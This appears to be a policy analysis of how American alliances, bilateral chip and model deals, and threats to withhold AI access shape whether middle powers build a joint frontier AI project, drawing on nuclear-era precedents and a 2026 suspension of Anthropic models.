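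The United States shut down Taiwan's secret uranium enrichment programme in 1978, then learned of further work about a decade later from an official who defected. Australia had a treaty with the United States but no American troops to back it, and it worked towards a bomb until a newly elected Labor government ratified the NPT in 1973. Lanoszka finds little sign that American pressure was decisive in Australia's case.

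Japan chose a middle course. As the United States prepared to leave Vietnam, the Japanese government gave national priority to uranium enrichment technology, which would let Japan build a bomb later if it needed one. Japan had no weapons programme, and it ratified the NPT in 1976.

Lanoszka is sceptical partly because he defines the problem broadly. He includes any effort to obtain enrichment or plutonium technology without proper safeguards, so Japan's hedging counts against its alliance with the United States. The record looks better if only building a bomb counts, since Britain and France are the only formal American treaty allies on his list that did so. His conclusion is also hard to reconcile with a statistical finding he cites, that defenders restrain existing programmes more than they prevent new ones. There are too few cases to be confident in either pattern.

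### Britain: in, out and back in

Britain came closest to joint development. It took part in the American bomb project, was excluded from further work and later regained access.

Early in the Second World War, a British government committee concluded that a uranium bomb was feasible. When President Roosevelt suggested working together in October 1941, the British thought they were ahead and responded coolly. By the end of 1942 the Americans had overtaken them and were restricting what they shared. Prime Minister Winston Churchill had to negotiate his way back in, and he and Roosevelt signed the Quebec Agreement in August 1943. Its main terms were:

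- neither country would use the bomb against the other
- neither would use it against anyone else without the other's consent
- neither would pass information to third parties without the other's consent
- the American president would decide what share of any post-war commercial benefits Britain received
- a joint committee in Washington, which included a Canadian, would oversee the collaboration.

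British scientists then moved to the United States to work on the Manhattan Project, some at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory. Britain gained knowledge and, on paper, a veto over the bomb's use, while the United States had the factories and the finished weapons. In September 1944 Roosevelt and Churchill also agreed that full collaboration should continue after the war.

Both agreements were secret, and neither was a treaty. Roosevelt died in April 1945. In 1946 Congress, most of whose members had never heard of the Quebec Agreement, passed the McMahon Act. The act barred Americans from sharing atomic weapons information with any other country, with penalties that included life imprisonment and death. It made no exception for Britain, which had helped to develop the bomb.

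The British government decided in 1947 to build its own atomic bomb. Lanoszka argues that it did so mainly because Britain had faced Nazi Germany without American help in 1940 and wanted to deter a similar attack, and because its leaders thought a great power had to have the bomb. British scientists had brought home much of what they needed to know. In 1948 Britain gave up its veto over American use of the bomb in exchange for limited technical cooperation. Hopes for a fuller agreement collapsed in 1950, when Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had worked in the British team at Los Alamos, confessed to spying for the Soviet Union. Britain tested its first atomic bomb in October 1952 and its first true hydrogen bomb in 1957.

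Cooperation resumed in 1958, when Congress amended the law to let the United States share weapons information with allies that had already made "substantial progress" on their own. The wording in effect described Britain, and the two governments signed a mutual defence agreement that July. Lanoszka emphasises other causes: President Eisenhower was more willing to share nuclear technology, both sides wanted to mend relations after the Suez crisis of 1956, and the Soviet launch of the Sputnik satellite in 1957 had alarmed the whole alliance.

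Given the new law, Britain probably needed an independent bomb to be readmitted, but the bomb alone was not enough. France tested one in 1960, yet Washington did not begin to seek nuclear cooperation with France until the late 1960s.

Renewed access to American nuclear technology made Britain dependent in a new way. Britain received 60 American Thor missiles, but the United States kept control of their warheads. Britain's own missile designs proved unsatisfactory, so it came to rely on Skybolt, an American missile that the Kennedy administration cancelled in 1962. In its place, Britain accepted American Polaris missiles for its submarines and gave the United States the use of a submarine base in Scotland. Britain still builds its own submarines and warheads and can fire the warheads on its own authority, but it obtains its missiles from the United States. France, which had a stronger economy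 and needed American technology less, kept an independent force.

### How far the comparison reaches AI

A state that doubts its protector's guarantee can deter attackers with its own nuclear weapons, but a frontier AI model would do little to replace American troops. An ally that expected to lose its protection would probably spend on arms before AI. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Nonproliferation and strategic stability as US extended nuclear deterrence erodes* (2026) describes three kinds of military proliferation: new nuclear states, existing nuclear states with wider responsibilities, and larger stocks of precise conventional missiles. Each would compete with a joint AI project for money.

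Military reassurance would also do less to ease doubts about AI. Keeping a division in Korea addressed Park's fear directly, but it would not restore a South Korean company's access to an American model after a cut-off. An ally could trust the United States to defend it and still doubt its supply of AI, so Washington would have to make that supply more dependable as well.

Pressure through suppliers carries over better to AI, because a joint project would need imported chips. The Ford administration stopped a weak nuclear programme partly by persuading other countries to stop supplying it. The British case also shows the risk of relying on a promise between two leaders. Roosevelt and Churchill's agreements did not bind a later Congress, and Britain recovered because it had scientists who could carry on alone. A middle power that joined an American AI project on similar terms could lose its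 place as Britain did.

AI's large civilian value makes the comparison less exact. The bomb had no commercial market, so a government that gave it up lost little income. Giving up frontier AI could mean losing growth across the economy, which strengthens the case for joining a project and makes it harder for a protector to present the project as a threat. Leicht thinks trade can secure access for middle powers as long as AI remains mainly civilian. But he sees a trend towards treating AI as a security technology, and notes that America's close allies struggled to obtain nuclear technology. Civilian uses can also give the protector more leverage. South Korea, for example, gave way partly because it needed American help to generate electricity.

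No equivalent of the NPT forbids middle powers to develop frontier AI. The treaty gave Washington a rule it could ask allies to accept, and international inspectors to check compliance. For AI, the United States would have to set conditions ally by ally, through chip exports, access to models and perhaps defence. Britain's return to cooperation and West Germany's project with France and Italy both predate the treaty, so in this respect they resemble the situation of middle powers today more closely than South Korea's programme does.

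AI also goes out of date much faster than nuclear weapons. An atomic bomb of the 1952 type can still destroy a city, but British bombers were becoming obsolete within about a decade, and the need to replace them led Britain to depend on American missiles. An AI model can lose its lead within months, and the cost of the next one keeps rising. Britain used its progress on the bomb to regain American cooperation six years after its first test, but a group of middle powers that built one frontier model and then stopped spending would have far less to bargain with six years later. Japan's approach of holding a technology in reserve would also be harder to copy, because chips and training methods go out of date even when nobody uses them.

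## What protectors offer: bilateral deals on chips, models and defence

Since 2025 the United States has offered several partners AI chips, data centres or investment on separately negotiated terms, sometimes alongside arms sales or defence commitments. An access deal gives a state another country's AI models or chips on stated terms. It competes with a joint project because it meets much of the same need sooner and at lower cost.

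### How one offer can break up a coalition

In the decision model, an access deal raises r, the chance that the protector keeps supplying its AI. Take three moderately threatened states, each with r at 0.6, whose joint project has a 30% chance of success if all of them take part. Each expects to gain 12 and lose 7, so all three join. Washington then offers one of them a deal that raises its r to 0.8. That state's expected gain falls to 6, so it drops out. If its departure halves the project's chances, each of the other two also expects to gain only 6, and they drop out too, even though neither received an offer.

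If the three had bargained together and refused any deal that left one of them out, Washington would have had to improve its terms for all of them. Offers to one state at a time work best when that state is hard to replace. With these numbers, the remaining two give up only if the project's chance of success falls below 17.5%, so a protector would do well to start with an ally that holds something the others can't get elsewhere, such as Dutch chipmaking machines or South Korean memory.

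Defence offers affect the other side of the inequality, the expected loss from joining. If the protector doubles the value of its guarantee from 100 to 200 and joining still carries a 5% risk of losing it, the expected loss rises from 7 to 12. That cancels the expected gain from joining, even though the supply of AI is no more reliable than before.

Bilateral talks also let Washington ask each partner for what that partner has most of, such as money from the Gulf or factories from East Asia. Les Rencontres Économiques' *Power in the Twenty-First Century* describes President Trump's approach to Europe as "divide and conquer", since a cohesive bloc would be harder to pressure than its individual members.

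*The Future's Not Set*, a blog post by guywj, proposes that middle powers combine their chokepoints, the supply-chain steps that few suppliers control, to bargain for access to American models instead of building their own. The post concedes that Washington might split the coalition by offering members separate deals, but points out that Leicht's $500 billion joint project has the same weakness and costs far more. The bargaining coalition may be easier to split, though, because a separate offer of access gives its members what they joined to get, whereas members of a joint project also want a model that nobody else can switch off.

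### The main American arrangements

None of the main American arrangements commits governments to building a general-purpose model together. The closest they come is joint research on scientific uses of AI.

| Arrangement | Date | Main American offer | Main partner contribution | Kind of cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UAE acceleration partnership | May 2025 | Advanced chips for a 5-gigawatt campus | Land, energy and investment in the United States | Hosting and investment |
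| Saudi economic, AI and defence agreements | May and November 2025 | Chips, arms and closer defence ties | Investment in the United States | Supply, investment and arms sales |
| British Technology Prosperity Deal | September 2025 | Company investment in data centres | Research and nuclear expertise | Investment, research and testing |
| Japanese and South Korean Technology Prosperity Deals | October 2025 | Research ties, with lower tariffs agreed separately | Investment in the United States | Research, standards and exports |
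| Pax Silica | From December 2025 | A place in the American AI supply chain | Chipmaking, minerals and manufacturing | Supply-chain coordination |

### The Emirates: chips, money and a war

The United States named the United Arab Emirates (UAE) a Major Defense Partner in 2024, according to Morrison Foerster's *U.S.-UAE Cooperation Deepens, as BIS Eases Export Control Restrictions on UAE*. The designation signals close military cooperation but does not commit the United States to defend the UAE, and no treaty does either.

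The AI partnership dates from Trump's visit to Abu Dhabi in May 2025. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE/US Framework on Advanced Technology Cooperation* describes a 1-gigawatt data centre as the first part of a 5-gigawatt campus. The Emirati company G42 is building the campus and will operate it with American firms. The UAE promised to invest in digital infrastructure in the United States.

The campus's five gigawatts is roughly the power Leicht thinks a joint frontier project would need. But the U.S. Department of Commerce announced that the two governments had reserved the campus's compute for American hyperscalers (the largest cloud companies) and approved cloud providers. The UAE gets income, some chips of its own and a place in the American network, but no share in designing the models that run there.

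The security terms were meant above all to keep American chips out of Chinese hands. Combs (2025) reports in *UAE ambassador promotes technology security of AI acceleration plans with US* that Emirati buyers must follow physical and cybersecurity rules within a "Regulated Technology Environment". G42 is also testing a system that tracks each computing job on its clusters. The UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership* says this gives American partners a real-time view of how American chips are used.

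G42 had begun cutting its ties with China before the partnership. It said in 2023 that it was phasing out Chinese hardware. In 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in the company under an agreement that the embassy says sets binding standards on cybersecurity and export controls. These limits apply to particular companies and data centres, not the whole country. The state-backed telecoms group e& still counted Huawei among its partners in 2025.

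Delivery has been slow compared with the announcements. The United States authorised chip exports in November 2025, six months after the visit (Al Otaiba, 2025, *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on U.S. Commerce Department Authorization*), and the first batch had arrived by early May 2026 (Khaleej Times, 2026, *UAE a 'great American ally', says US official*). The ambassador had promised 200 megawatts of working capacity in 2026, or 4% of the planned campus (Al Otaiba, 2025, *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on the U.S.-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership*). In late October, that capacity was still expected by the end of the year (EconoTimes, *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services*). On its website, the embassy promises 500 megawatts for the same year.

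The terms improved sharply in July 2026, when the Commerce Department moved the UAE from a group of restricted destinations to one that contains NATO countries and other allies. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026) cited the UAE's status as a defence partner and its support for American security interests, including Operation Epic Fury, the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran in February. This is a clear and unusually open case of issue linkage, in which a government ties a concession in one field to behaviour in another.

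The UAE urged Washington to hold back from war with Iran and joined the fighting only after Iranian drones had struck it, according to Herald Business' *US rewards UAE with chip export relief after Iran war support*. Hindustan Times' *U.A.E. Rewarded With Coveted AI Chips for Supporting U.S. War in Iran* reports that it then carried out dozens of airstrikes and intercepted hundreds of missiles. This looks a lot like entrapment, except that the UAE came out of the war with better access to chips.

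Military help can't fully explain the UAE's access to chips, because Washington approved the first ones three months before the war began. The UAE had also promised to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States. Its national security adviser, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, who controls G42, and other investors had agreed to pay $500 million for 49% of a cryptocurrency firm started by the Trump family. The White House denies any conflict of interest. The war probably explains why the UAE gained an exemption from licences when it did, but not why it could buy chips in the first place. Other middle powers could hardly copy this combination of investment, business with the Trump family and airstrikes.

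The exemption is also narrower than the UAE's new status suggests. According to Mondaq's *BIS Upgrades The UAE From Country Group D To Country Group A*, exports of advanced chips to the UAE still need a licence unless the buyer is a government agency, one of eight named American companies or a firm that Washington has approved. State-owned corporations don't count as government agencies. Under the rule, which the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) published on 14 July, G42 and its subsidiary Core42 have approval for 270 days, or until about April 2027. After that they must become American companies or apply for approval again. Middle powers that wanted to train a shared model in Abu Dhabi would need Washington's permission to bring in the chips.

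### Saudi Arabia: more defence, fewer privileges

Saudi Arabia signed a formal defence agreement but received less favourable terms on chips. During Trump's visit to Riyadh in May 2025, Nvidia agreed to supply 18,000 advanced chips to Humain, an AI company that the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund had just set up. The White House also announced arms sales of almost $142 billion.

In November, when Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman visited Washington, the two governments signed a Strategic Artificial Intelligence Partnership and a Strategic Defense Agreement. Trump also named Saudi Arabia a major non-NATO ally, which makes it easier for the kingdom to buy American arms but doesn't oblige the United States to defend it. The Senate didn't vote on the defence agreement, so it has the same weakness as the pledge to Qatar. The Commerce Department then authorised Humain and G42 each to buy the equivalent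 of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, provided they met strict security and reporting requirements.

By July 2026 the UAE had joined a group of favoured destinations that didn't include Saudi Arabia, according to The Straits Times' *US makes it easier to export certain military items, AI chips*, so Saudi chip imports remained subject to licensing. A defence agreement evidently doesn't automatically bring easier access to AI. The Saudi deals cover hosting, supply and investment, and give Saudi Arabia no part in developing an American frontier model.

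### Britain, Japan and South Korea

Treaty allies such as Japan, South Korea and Britain started from a better position because they needed no special deal to buy Nvidia's chips. As Mondaq describes the rules, the chip licences apply to listed groups of countries and exempt destinations in the favoured groups, which include these three. Washington could instead offer them investment, research ties and relief from tariffs it had recently imposed.

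Britain signed its Technology Prosperity Deal with the United States in September 2025, during Trump's state visit. The memorandum is not binding and has no defence clauses. It covers AI, quantum computing and civil nuclear power, and includes plans for joint research on AI for medicine and fusion energy. American technology companies announced about £31 billion of investment in Britain at the same time, mostly for data centres and other AI infrastructure.

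Leicht had held up this deal as a model for other middle powers. In *Forging a Pax Silica* (December 2025), he relayed reports that the United States had stopped delivering on it, apparently to win concessions on unrelated trade and foreign policy issues. He asked how allies could judge a technology deal on its merits if Washington mixed it with other demands, and admitted he hadn't heard a good answer.

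Some cooperation between the two countries continued after the halt. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) notes that in July 2026 the British and American government institutes that test AI published a joint assessment of the hacking abilities of Kimi K3, a Chinese open model. Joint testing requires little of either government and gives both information they want, and it continued without their having to settle their trade disputes first.

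Japan and South Korea signed similar deals on consecutive days in October 2025. The deals cover AI, quantum computing and other technologies, and include promises to work more closely on technical standards and on selling AI systems to other countries. In separate trade agreements, Japan pledged to invest $550 billion in the United States and South Korea $350 billion, in return for lower tariffs.

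South Korea's bargain also included defence. A joint fact sheet in November 2025 set out the tariff and investment terms, South Korean purchases of $25 billion of American military equipment by 2030, and American support for South Korea's plan to build nuclear-powered attack submarines. A South Korean government that wanted to withdraw from one part would have to consider how that might affect the others.

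Japan and South Korea are both still developing their own models. Japan has Noetra, and South Korea has several domestic groups competing in its Sovereign AI Foundation Model project. According to South Korean government figures cited by Brookings, Epoch AI added four Korean models from the first half of 2026 to its list of notable models. Leicht's *Import Imperatives* recommends combining several import deals with less advanced models built at home, as both governments are doing. The deals seem to have weakened the case for pooling resources with other states more than the case for national programmes, although both countries were already wary of pooling before they signed.

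### Pax Silica: separate bargains in one club

In December 2025 Jacob Helberg, an Under Secretary of State, announced the Pax Silica supply-chain partnership. According to Leicht, the United States lets its partners import and take part in American software and AI infrastructure, and in exchange they open up their chip manufacturing, critical minerals and advanced production.

By September 2026 Pax Silica had 24 signatories, including Japan, South Korea, the UAE and the European Union. France at first opposed EU membership, and the EU joined only in late June, according to Brookings. The cut-off of Anthropic's models earlier that month evidently didn't deter the EU, though it may have come too late to affect a nearly final decision.

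Members of the partnership coordinate on supply chains, but they don't pool money or compute to build a model, and they don't promise to defend one another. Brookings sees value in the partnership as protection against Chinese pressure. But it argues that Japan and South Korea joined early because middle powers had built no comparable framework of their own, so the American one became the default.

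The draft State Department letter about "duplicative initiatives" shows how membership might come to limit joint projects. It was addressed to the 35 signatories of a separate American statement on AI from June 2026, a larger group than Pax Silica. Brookings thinks the immediate target was the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which China launched in July with 29 founding members. Kazakhstan had joined both. But the draft never names China, and its wording is broad enough to cover a project among American allies.

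So far, membership hasn't kept Europeans out of joint development. Seven European states launched their shared laboratory less than six months after the EU signed. The laboratory may have been too small to worry Washington, which could respond differently to a project on the scale Leicht describes.

Leicht thinks Pax Silica could last if the United States comes to depend on what its allies make. He argues that shared values have not kept alliances steady through changes of government, but that mutual dependence might. He warns, however, that American policy aims to bring home the industries that give allies their bargaining power. If the Dutch company ASML shared enough know-how for its most advanced machines to be made in America, the Netherlands would give up its advantage. He also expects deals to become much harder to defend to voters, who will start to care about the terms as AI grows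 from about 1% of an economy towards 20%.

### Importing AI or building it

Leicht and Dean Ball, who has worked on AI policy at the White House, argue for importing frontier AI because they think middle powers can't win the race to build it. They warn against "waiting for a sovereign solution that never arrives". Their programme includes reforming the public sector, finding a part of the AI economy where a country is hard to replace, and supporting workers as income shifts to capital and to the countries where AI is built.

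All of it depends on a steady supply of imported AI. Leicht and Ball ask what contracts, technology and institutions could secure lasting access. The American deals don't do so convincingly, because they mainly cover chips, data centres and investment, and don't oblige the United States to keep the best models available. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that when Washington restricted Anthropic's models in June 2026, companies and governments in allied countries lost access without warning or contractual remedy.

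Leicht's mix of import deals and weaker home-grown models would protect a country if one company raised its prices or went bankrupt. It would offer less protection against the US government, which could suspend every American supplier with a single order. The quality of the home-grown models would then matter much more.

He told Reed that integration with the American supply chain should come first, with a joint frontier model as the fallback if the bilateral route failed. But at the rate he expects the price to rise, spending two years finding out whether the bilateral route works would add $400 billion, making the fallback less affordable for the governments that might need it. Importing first and building later is therefore harder than his ranking implies.

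The best evidence for importing AI comes from the Gulf. The UAE went from case-by-case chip licences to a broad exemption in 14 months, far faster than any group of middle powers could have built a frontier model. In exchange, the UAE accepted monitoring and tight limits on who may use the chips, and its main AI company may have to change its nationality.

### Would written terms be enough?

Chatham House accepts that alignment with a superpower can be the most rational choice, particularly for a state with an acute security threat or little technical capacity. It wants such states to practise "informed dependence", with a written agreement that sets out each side's obligations, guarantees of access, rules on data and the conditions under which either side may suspend the arrangement. They should also keep enough expertise at home to test foreign systems and leave if the terms get worse.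 Chatham House advises them to use assets such as energy, location and market access to bargain when they sign, while they still can.

It treats the UAE as a successful example of a country giving up full technological independence from a position of strength and winning large concessions in return. The July rule's written terms are precise, but they appear in an American regulation that the Commerce Department can change without Emirati consent, and they place duties mostly on buyers. The rule does not oblige the United States to supply a certain number of chips or to compensate the UAE if deliveries stop.

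Britain also had a written agreement, but it was a non-binding memorandum and didn't prevent the halt. Writing the terms down seems useful mainly for showing who broke them. To hold, an agreement also needs to penalise a breach, whether through a ratified treaty, payments due on suspension or the loss of something the protector values. Woodward and Rogoyski also call for negotiated access guarantees, alongside open models, pooled regional capacity and control over where models run.

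Japan and South Korea have followed the advice on exit options better than the UAE has, because their industrial groups are training their own models. The UAE's ambassador said in May 2026, "We are not hedging", but the UAE had agreed a year earlier to put tens of billions of euros into a large AI campus in France, so even a government that declares complete loyalty may want a second partner.

### Does integration lead to capture?

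Cristina Caffarra, a competition economist, thinks seeking better terms is a mistake. *"Middle Power Leverage" is Vassalage with Better Branding* (Caffarra, 2026) responds to an essay in which Leicht proposed combining American models with European factories and industrial data. Leicht argued that neither side could exploit the relationship because each would need the other. Caffarra thinks the partnership would extend Europe's dependence on American cloud companies to its factories.

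Caffarra argues that rents, the profits a firm can earn above what competition would normally allow, go to the side with more bargaining power, which depends on what each side could do without the other. A manufacturer has choices before it signs, but very few once it has built its production around one company's model, running on that company's chosen cloud. The model would also need access to the manufacturer's designs, prices, contracts and correspondence, and Caffarra doubts that this information would stay in Europe. In a later article, *‘Middle Power Leverage’ is a Trap for Europe's Industrial AI* (2026), she adds that long-term contracts can almost never be enforced as circumstances change.

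She draws on Europe's experience with American search engines, app stores and online marketplaces. European businesses built on these platforms expecting fair access and a fair share of the profits. The platforms needed businesses in general but could do without almost any one of them, because there were two main app stores and about two million apps.

The comparison with app developers may exaggerate the danger for large manufacturers. There are far fewer leading machine-builders than app developers, and a company that uses AI in its factories might be able to switch models if it plans for that from the start. Brookings therefore recommends portable workloads, systems that can move from one supplier to another. Few European factories yet depend on one American model enough for anyone to measure the cost of switching, so Caffarra relies on reasoning and the platform precedent.

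The government deals give her some support. The plan for G42 to become an American company, mostly owned by American investors, is the closest thing on record to the capture she predicts. Britain's experience fits her claim that terms don't hold. The UAE's terms changed too, but in its favour. It gained bargaining power when Washington needed money and military help. An ally without anything that Washington urgently wants would probably do worse.

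Caffarra proposes instead that Europe build its own computing infrastructure and choose its own models. She doesn't think access to the best American models is essential, since open models, many of them Chinese, have narrowed the gap and European firms already use them. If she is right, V in the decision model is small, and a $500 billion race to the frontier is as poor an investment as dependence on American firms. Her argument supports shared data centres much better than it supports a shared frontier model.

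Her point about outside options supports building some joint capacity, even for states that plan to keep importing. A middle power with a decent shared model to fall back on would have less to lose by walking away, so it could ask Washington for better terms. A state outside the project might also get better terms if Washington feared it would join, which gives each government another reason to let the others pay for it.

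## What protectors can withhold: AI models, chips and intelligence

A protector can withhold the same supplies that make an access deal attractive. The United States can cut an ally off from AI models, chips or intelligence, and it can make the ally's exports more expensive. In recent years it has used or threatened each of these measures against friendly governments, usually in disputes unrelated to joint AI development.

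### Four levers and how they combine

| Lever | How fast it works | What it costs the United States | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI models | Hours | Sales, and the trust of foreign customers | Anthropic's models, June 2026 |
| Intelligence | Days | Influence over the partner, which also fights less well | Ukraine, March 2025 |
| Trade | Weeks | Higher prices for American buyers | Tariff threat over Greenland, January 2026 |
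| Chip exports | Months to years | Sales by Nvidia and other chip companies | Caps on most countries, issued in January 2025 |

Withholding a closed model takes effect faster than withholding chips. The model runs on its developer's servers, so an ally loses access as soon as the developer obeys an order to cut it off. An ally keeps the chips already installed in its own data centres, so an export ban hurts only as rivals add new ones. A ban could still be decisive for a joint project. OpenAI's compute roughly tripled in 2025. If a project started with the same compute as a rival growing at that rate and then received no more chips, it would have a ninth of the rival's compute after two years.

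The United States has already tried to limit some allies' access to chips. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued a rule that gave 18 close partners nearly unrestricted access to advanced chips and capped sales to most other countries. The 18 included ten EU members but left out the other 17, including Poland, though most of those belonged to NATO. The Trump administration cancelled the rule in May 2025, two days before companies had to comply with it. That August, Trump threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries whose digital taxes and regulations he considered unfair to American technology companies.

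Trump's August threat tied chips and tariffs to tax policy, an example of issue linkage. Linkage is useful to a protector because its strongest threat, such as withdrawing troops from Japan, is often its least believable. Tariffs and intelligence sharing are easier to use because Washington can turn them on and off within days. In the decision model, the moderately threatened state with an unreliable AI supplier expects to gain 12 from joining and lose 7. If it also sees a 60% chance of losing 10 to tariffs, its expected loss rises to 13 and it stays out, even if no one mentions the defence treaty.

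### Huawei: a threat that Washington did not carry out

From 2018 American officials pressed allies to keep Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company, out of their 5G networks, arguing that Beijing could use the equipment to spy on those countries. In February 2019 Mike Pompeo, then secretary of state, said the United States would be unable to share information with countries that put Huawei equipment in their critical systems. A month later the American ambassador in Berlin gave the German economy minister a similar warning about cooperation between the two countries' security agencies.

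In January 2020 the British government defied American threats to restrict intelligence sharing and decided to let Huawei supply up to 35% of the less sensitive parts of its 5G networks. The two countries went on sharing intelligence. In May the US Commerce Department moved to stop Huawei obtaining chips made with American technology anywhere in the world. Britain's cyber security agency concluded that it could no longer vouch for the company's equipment, and in July the government banned new purchases from the end of the year and told operators to remove what they had by the end of 2027. Ministers expected the decisions to delay 5G by two to three years and cost up to £2 billion. Members of the governing party had also been demanding a ban, so American pressure was not the only cause.

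Germany held out longer, until July 2024, when it agreed with its operators to remove Chinese components from the core of their 5G networks by the end of 2026. There is no public sign that Washington reduced intelligence sharing in the meantime.

The US threat to limit intelligence sharing did not persuade Britain to ban Huawei from its 5G networks, but US restrictions on the company's chip supplies did. This suggests that a chip ban would threaten a joint AI project more than warnings about the alliance would. But allies couldn't know in advance that Washington was bluffing, and Congress later made the link between Huawei and US military protection more formal by telling the Pentagon to consider Huawei equipment when deciding where to base troops and major weapons.

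### Ukraine: a threat that it did

On 28 February 2025 Trump and President Volodymyr Zelensky of Ukraine argued on camera in the White House. Within days the United States paused arms deliveries, and on 5 March John Ratcliffe, the CIA director, confirmed that it had also paused intelligence sharing. Ukraine used American intelligence to aim long-range weapons and get early warning of missile attacks. Maxar, an American satellite company, also blocked Ukrainian users from images they received through a US government programme.

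After about a week of pressure, Ukraine accepted an American proposal for a 30-day ceasefire at talks in Saudi Arabia on 11 March, and the United States lifted both pauses. This is close to the most favourable case for a protector, because Ukraine was at war and had no quick substitute for what the United States had withheld. Ukraine also gave up fairly little, because the ceasefire depended on Russia, which did not accept it.

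Other governments also responded to the pause. On the day that Ratcliffe confirmed it, President Emmanuel Macron offered to discuss extending France's nuclear deterrent to its European allies, and Canada soon ordered a review of its purchase of American F-35 fighters. By January 2026 Macron was saying that France supplied two thirds of Ukraine's intelligence. He had reason to overstate the figure, and Ukraine, unlike America's treaty allies, never had a defence treaty with the United States. Even so, a week's pause prompted allies to spend money on replacing intelligence that they had previously been content to get from the United States.

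### The June 2026 cut-off

Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, announced a model called Mythos in April 2026. It was so good at finding software flaws that the company offered it only to selected organisations, which could use it to repair their own systems through a programme called Project Glasswing.

Foreign access soon became a matter between governments. According to Jiji Press' *Japan Seen Obtaining Access to Mythos AI Model Soon* (2026), Japan's finance minister, Katayama Satsuki, said that US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent had told her at a meeting on 12 May that Japan would get the model within two weeks. On 2 June Anthropic extended access to about 150 more organisations, including Japan's government and several Japanese banks. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) places these organisations in 15 countries. Anthropic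 also offered access to the EU after weeks of negotiation.

On 9 June Anthropic released two new versions. Mythos 5 went to a small number of Glasswing partners. Fable 5, the same underlying model with much stronger safeguards, went on general sale. Researchers at Amazon then found a way around some of Fable's safeguards, and Amazon's chief executive called Bessent about it, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026). David Sacks, a Trump adviser, said the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused.

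On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a US government order to suspend access to two of its models for all foreign nationals inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, required a licence for any export, re-export or domestic transfer of the models. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality as they logged in, so it disabled both models for everybody, including Americans. Its older models stayed available.

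Anthropic disputed the reason for the order. It said the technique had turned up only minor flaws. In its later tests, several weaker models, including a Chinese one, could find the same flaws. An administration official told Axios that the models had to stay locked until the government had strengthened its own defences. Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* reported another motive, a suspicion that a Chinese group had gained access to Mythos.

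Access returned in stages, starting with Americans:

- On 26 June Lutnick let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners", all of them American.
- On 30 June the Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models.
- On 1 July Fable 5 returned to users worldwide, while Anthropic was still negotiating with the US government over Mythos 5 for its foreign partners.
- In September the EU's cybersecurity agency began testing Mythos 5, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. By then Anthropic had a newer version, which the agency did not have.

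The interruption lasted 19 days for ordinary customers, but European cyber defenders waited about three months. The US also attached conditions to lifting the controls. Sobhan's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026) reported that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, cooperate with the government over future models and report malicious activity, and that Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the restrictions. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic also promised the US government early access to its most capable models and a share of its computing power for testing, but it made no equivalent promises to allied governments.

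Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, calls this the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model. Export specialists doubted that it was lawful, because customers use a model remotely and nothing physically leaves the country. Anthropic complied within hours, so these doubts did not help anyone at the time.

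The order did not target allies. Leicht calls them "mere collateral damage" of American domestic policy and thinks the administration used export controls because no other tool was as effective at short notice. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, also published an argument that the episode was a security problem in need of better rules, not a "kill switch" aimed at Europe. In one respect, this is worse for allies than the Huawei dispute or the pause in intelligence sharing with Ukraine, because they had no concession to offer. Ukraine could get its intelligence back by accepting a ceasefire, but in June 2026 Washington wanted nothing from Britain or Japan.

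The nationality rule would also affect a joint project directly. Leicht expects such a project to depend on American coding agents for roughly its first 18 months, and an order like this one could remove the best of them overnight. But the rule could also help the project recruit. It would need to hire Canadian, French and British researchers from American laboratories, and barring them from their own employer's best model would give them a reason to consider leaving.

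### Britain's request for an exemption

Britain spent the weekend after the order asking the White House to exempt its nationals and companies. A source close to Trump told the Telegraph that there was "zero chance" of this. The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban* and City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban* both repeat the remark, so their accounts of the refusal rest on the same anonymous source. An American official separately said it would be illogical to exempt any country, even a member of the G7 group of large democracies.

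Washington later lifted the controls for everyone at once, without restoring any ally's access early, which fits these reports. According to City AM, administration officials had already indicated that a general rollback was more likely than one for particular allies.

The refusal matters for Leicht's view that Britain is the ally most likely to win a broad exemption from export controls. Britain has had an intelligence partnership with the United States since the Second World War, and its AI Security Institute helped test Fable's safeguards before the launch, but Britain received no exception in June. It might still get one under a permanent licensing system, where officials would have time to distinguish between countries.

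### What allied governments did next

G7 leaders met in Evian, France, from 15 to 17 June, while the models were still offline. They discussed a "trusted partners" scheme that would let chosen countries or companies use advanced American models, according to Stargardter's *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access*. The allies' main collective response was to ask for better access to American AI.

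France reacted most sharply. Macron called the order "strictly nationalist" and said nobody would buy American AI that Washington might shut off at any moment. On 16 June the prime minister, Sébastien Lecornu, announced that France would adopt a model based on Mistral's technology, and that its domestic intelligence agency had chosen the French company ChapsVision to replace Palantir, an American data analysis firm (Kim, *Mythos Export Controls?*, 2026). An intelligence agency can't choose a new data system in four days, so much of this must have been under way before the order. Macron also promoted joint work on AI with India, which has no American security guarantee to lose.

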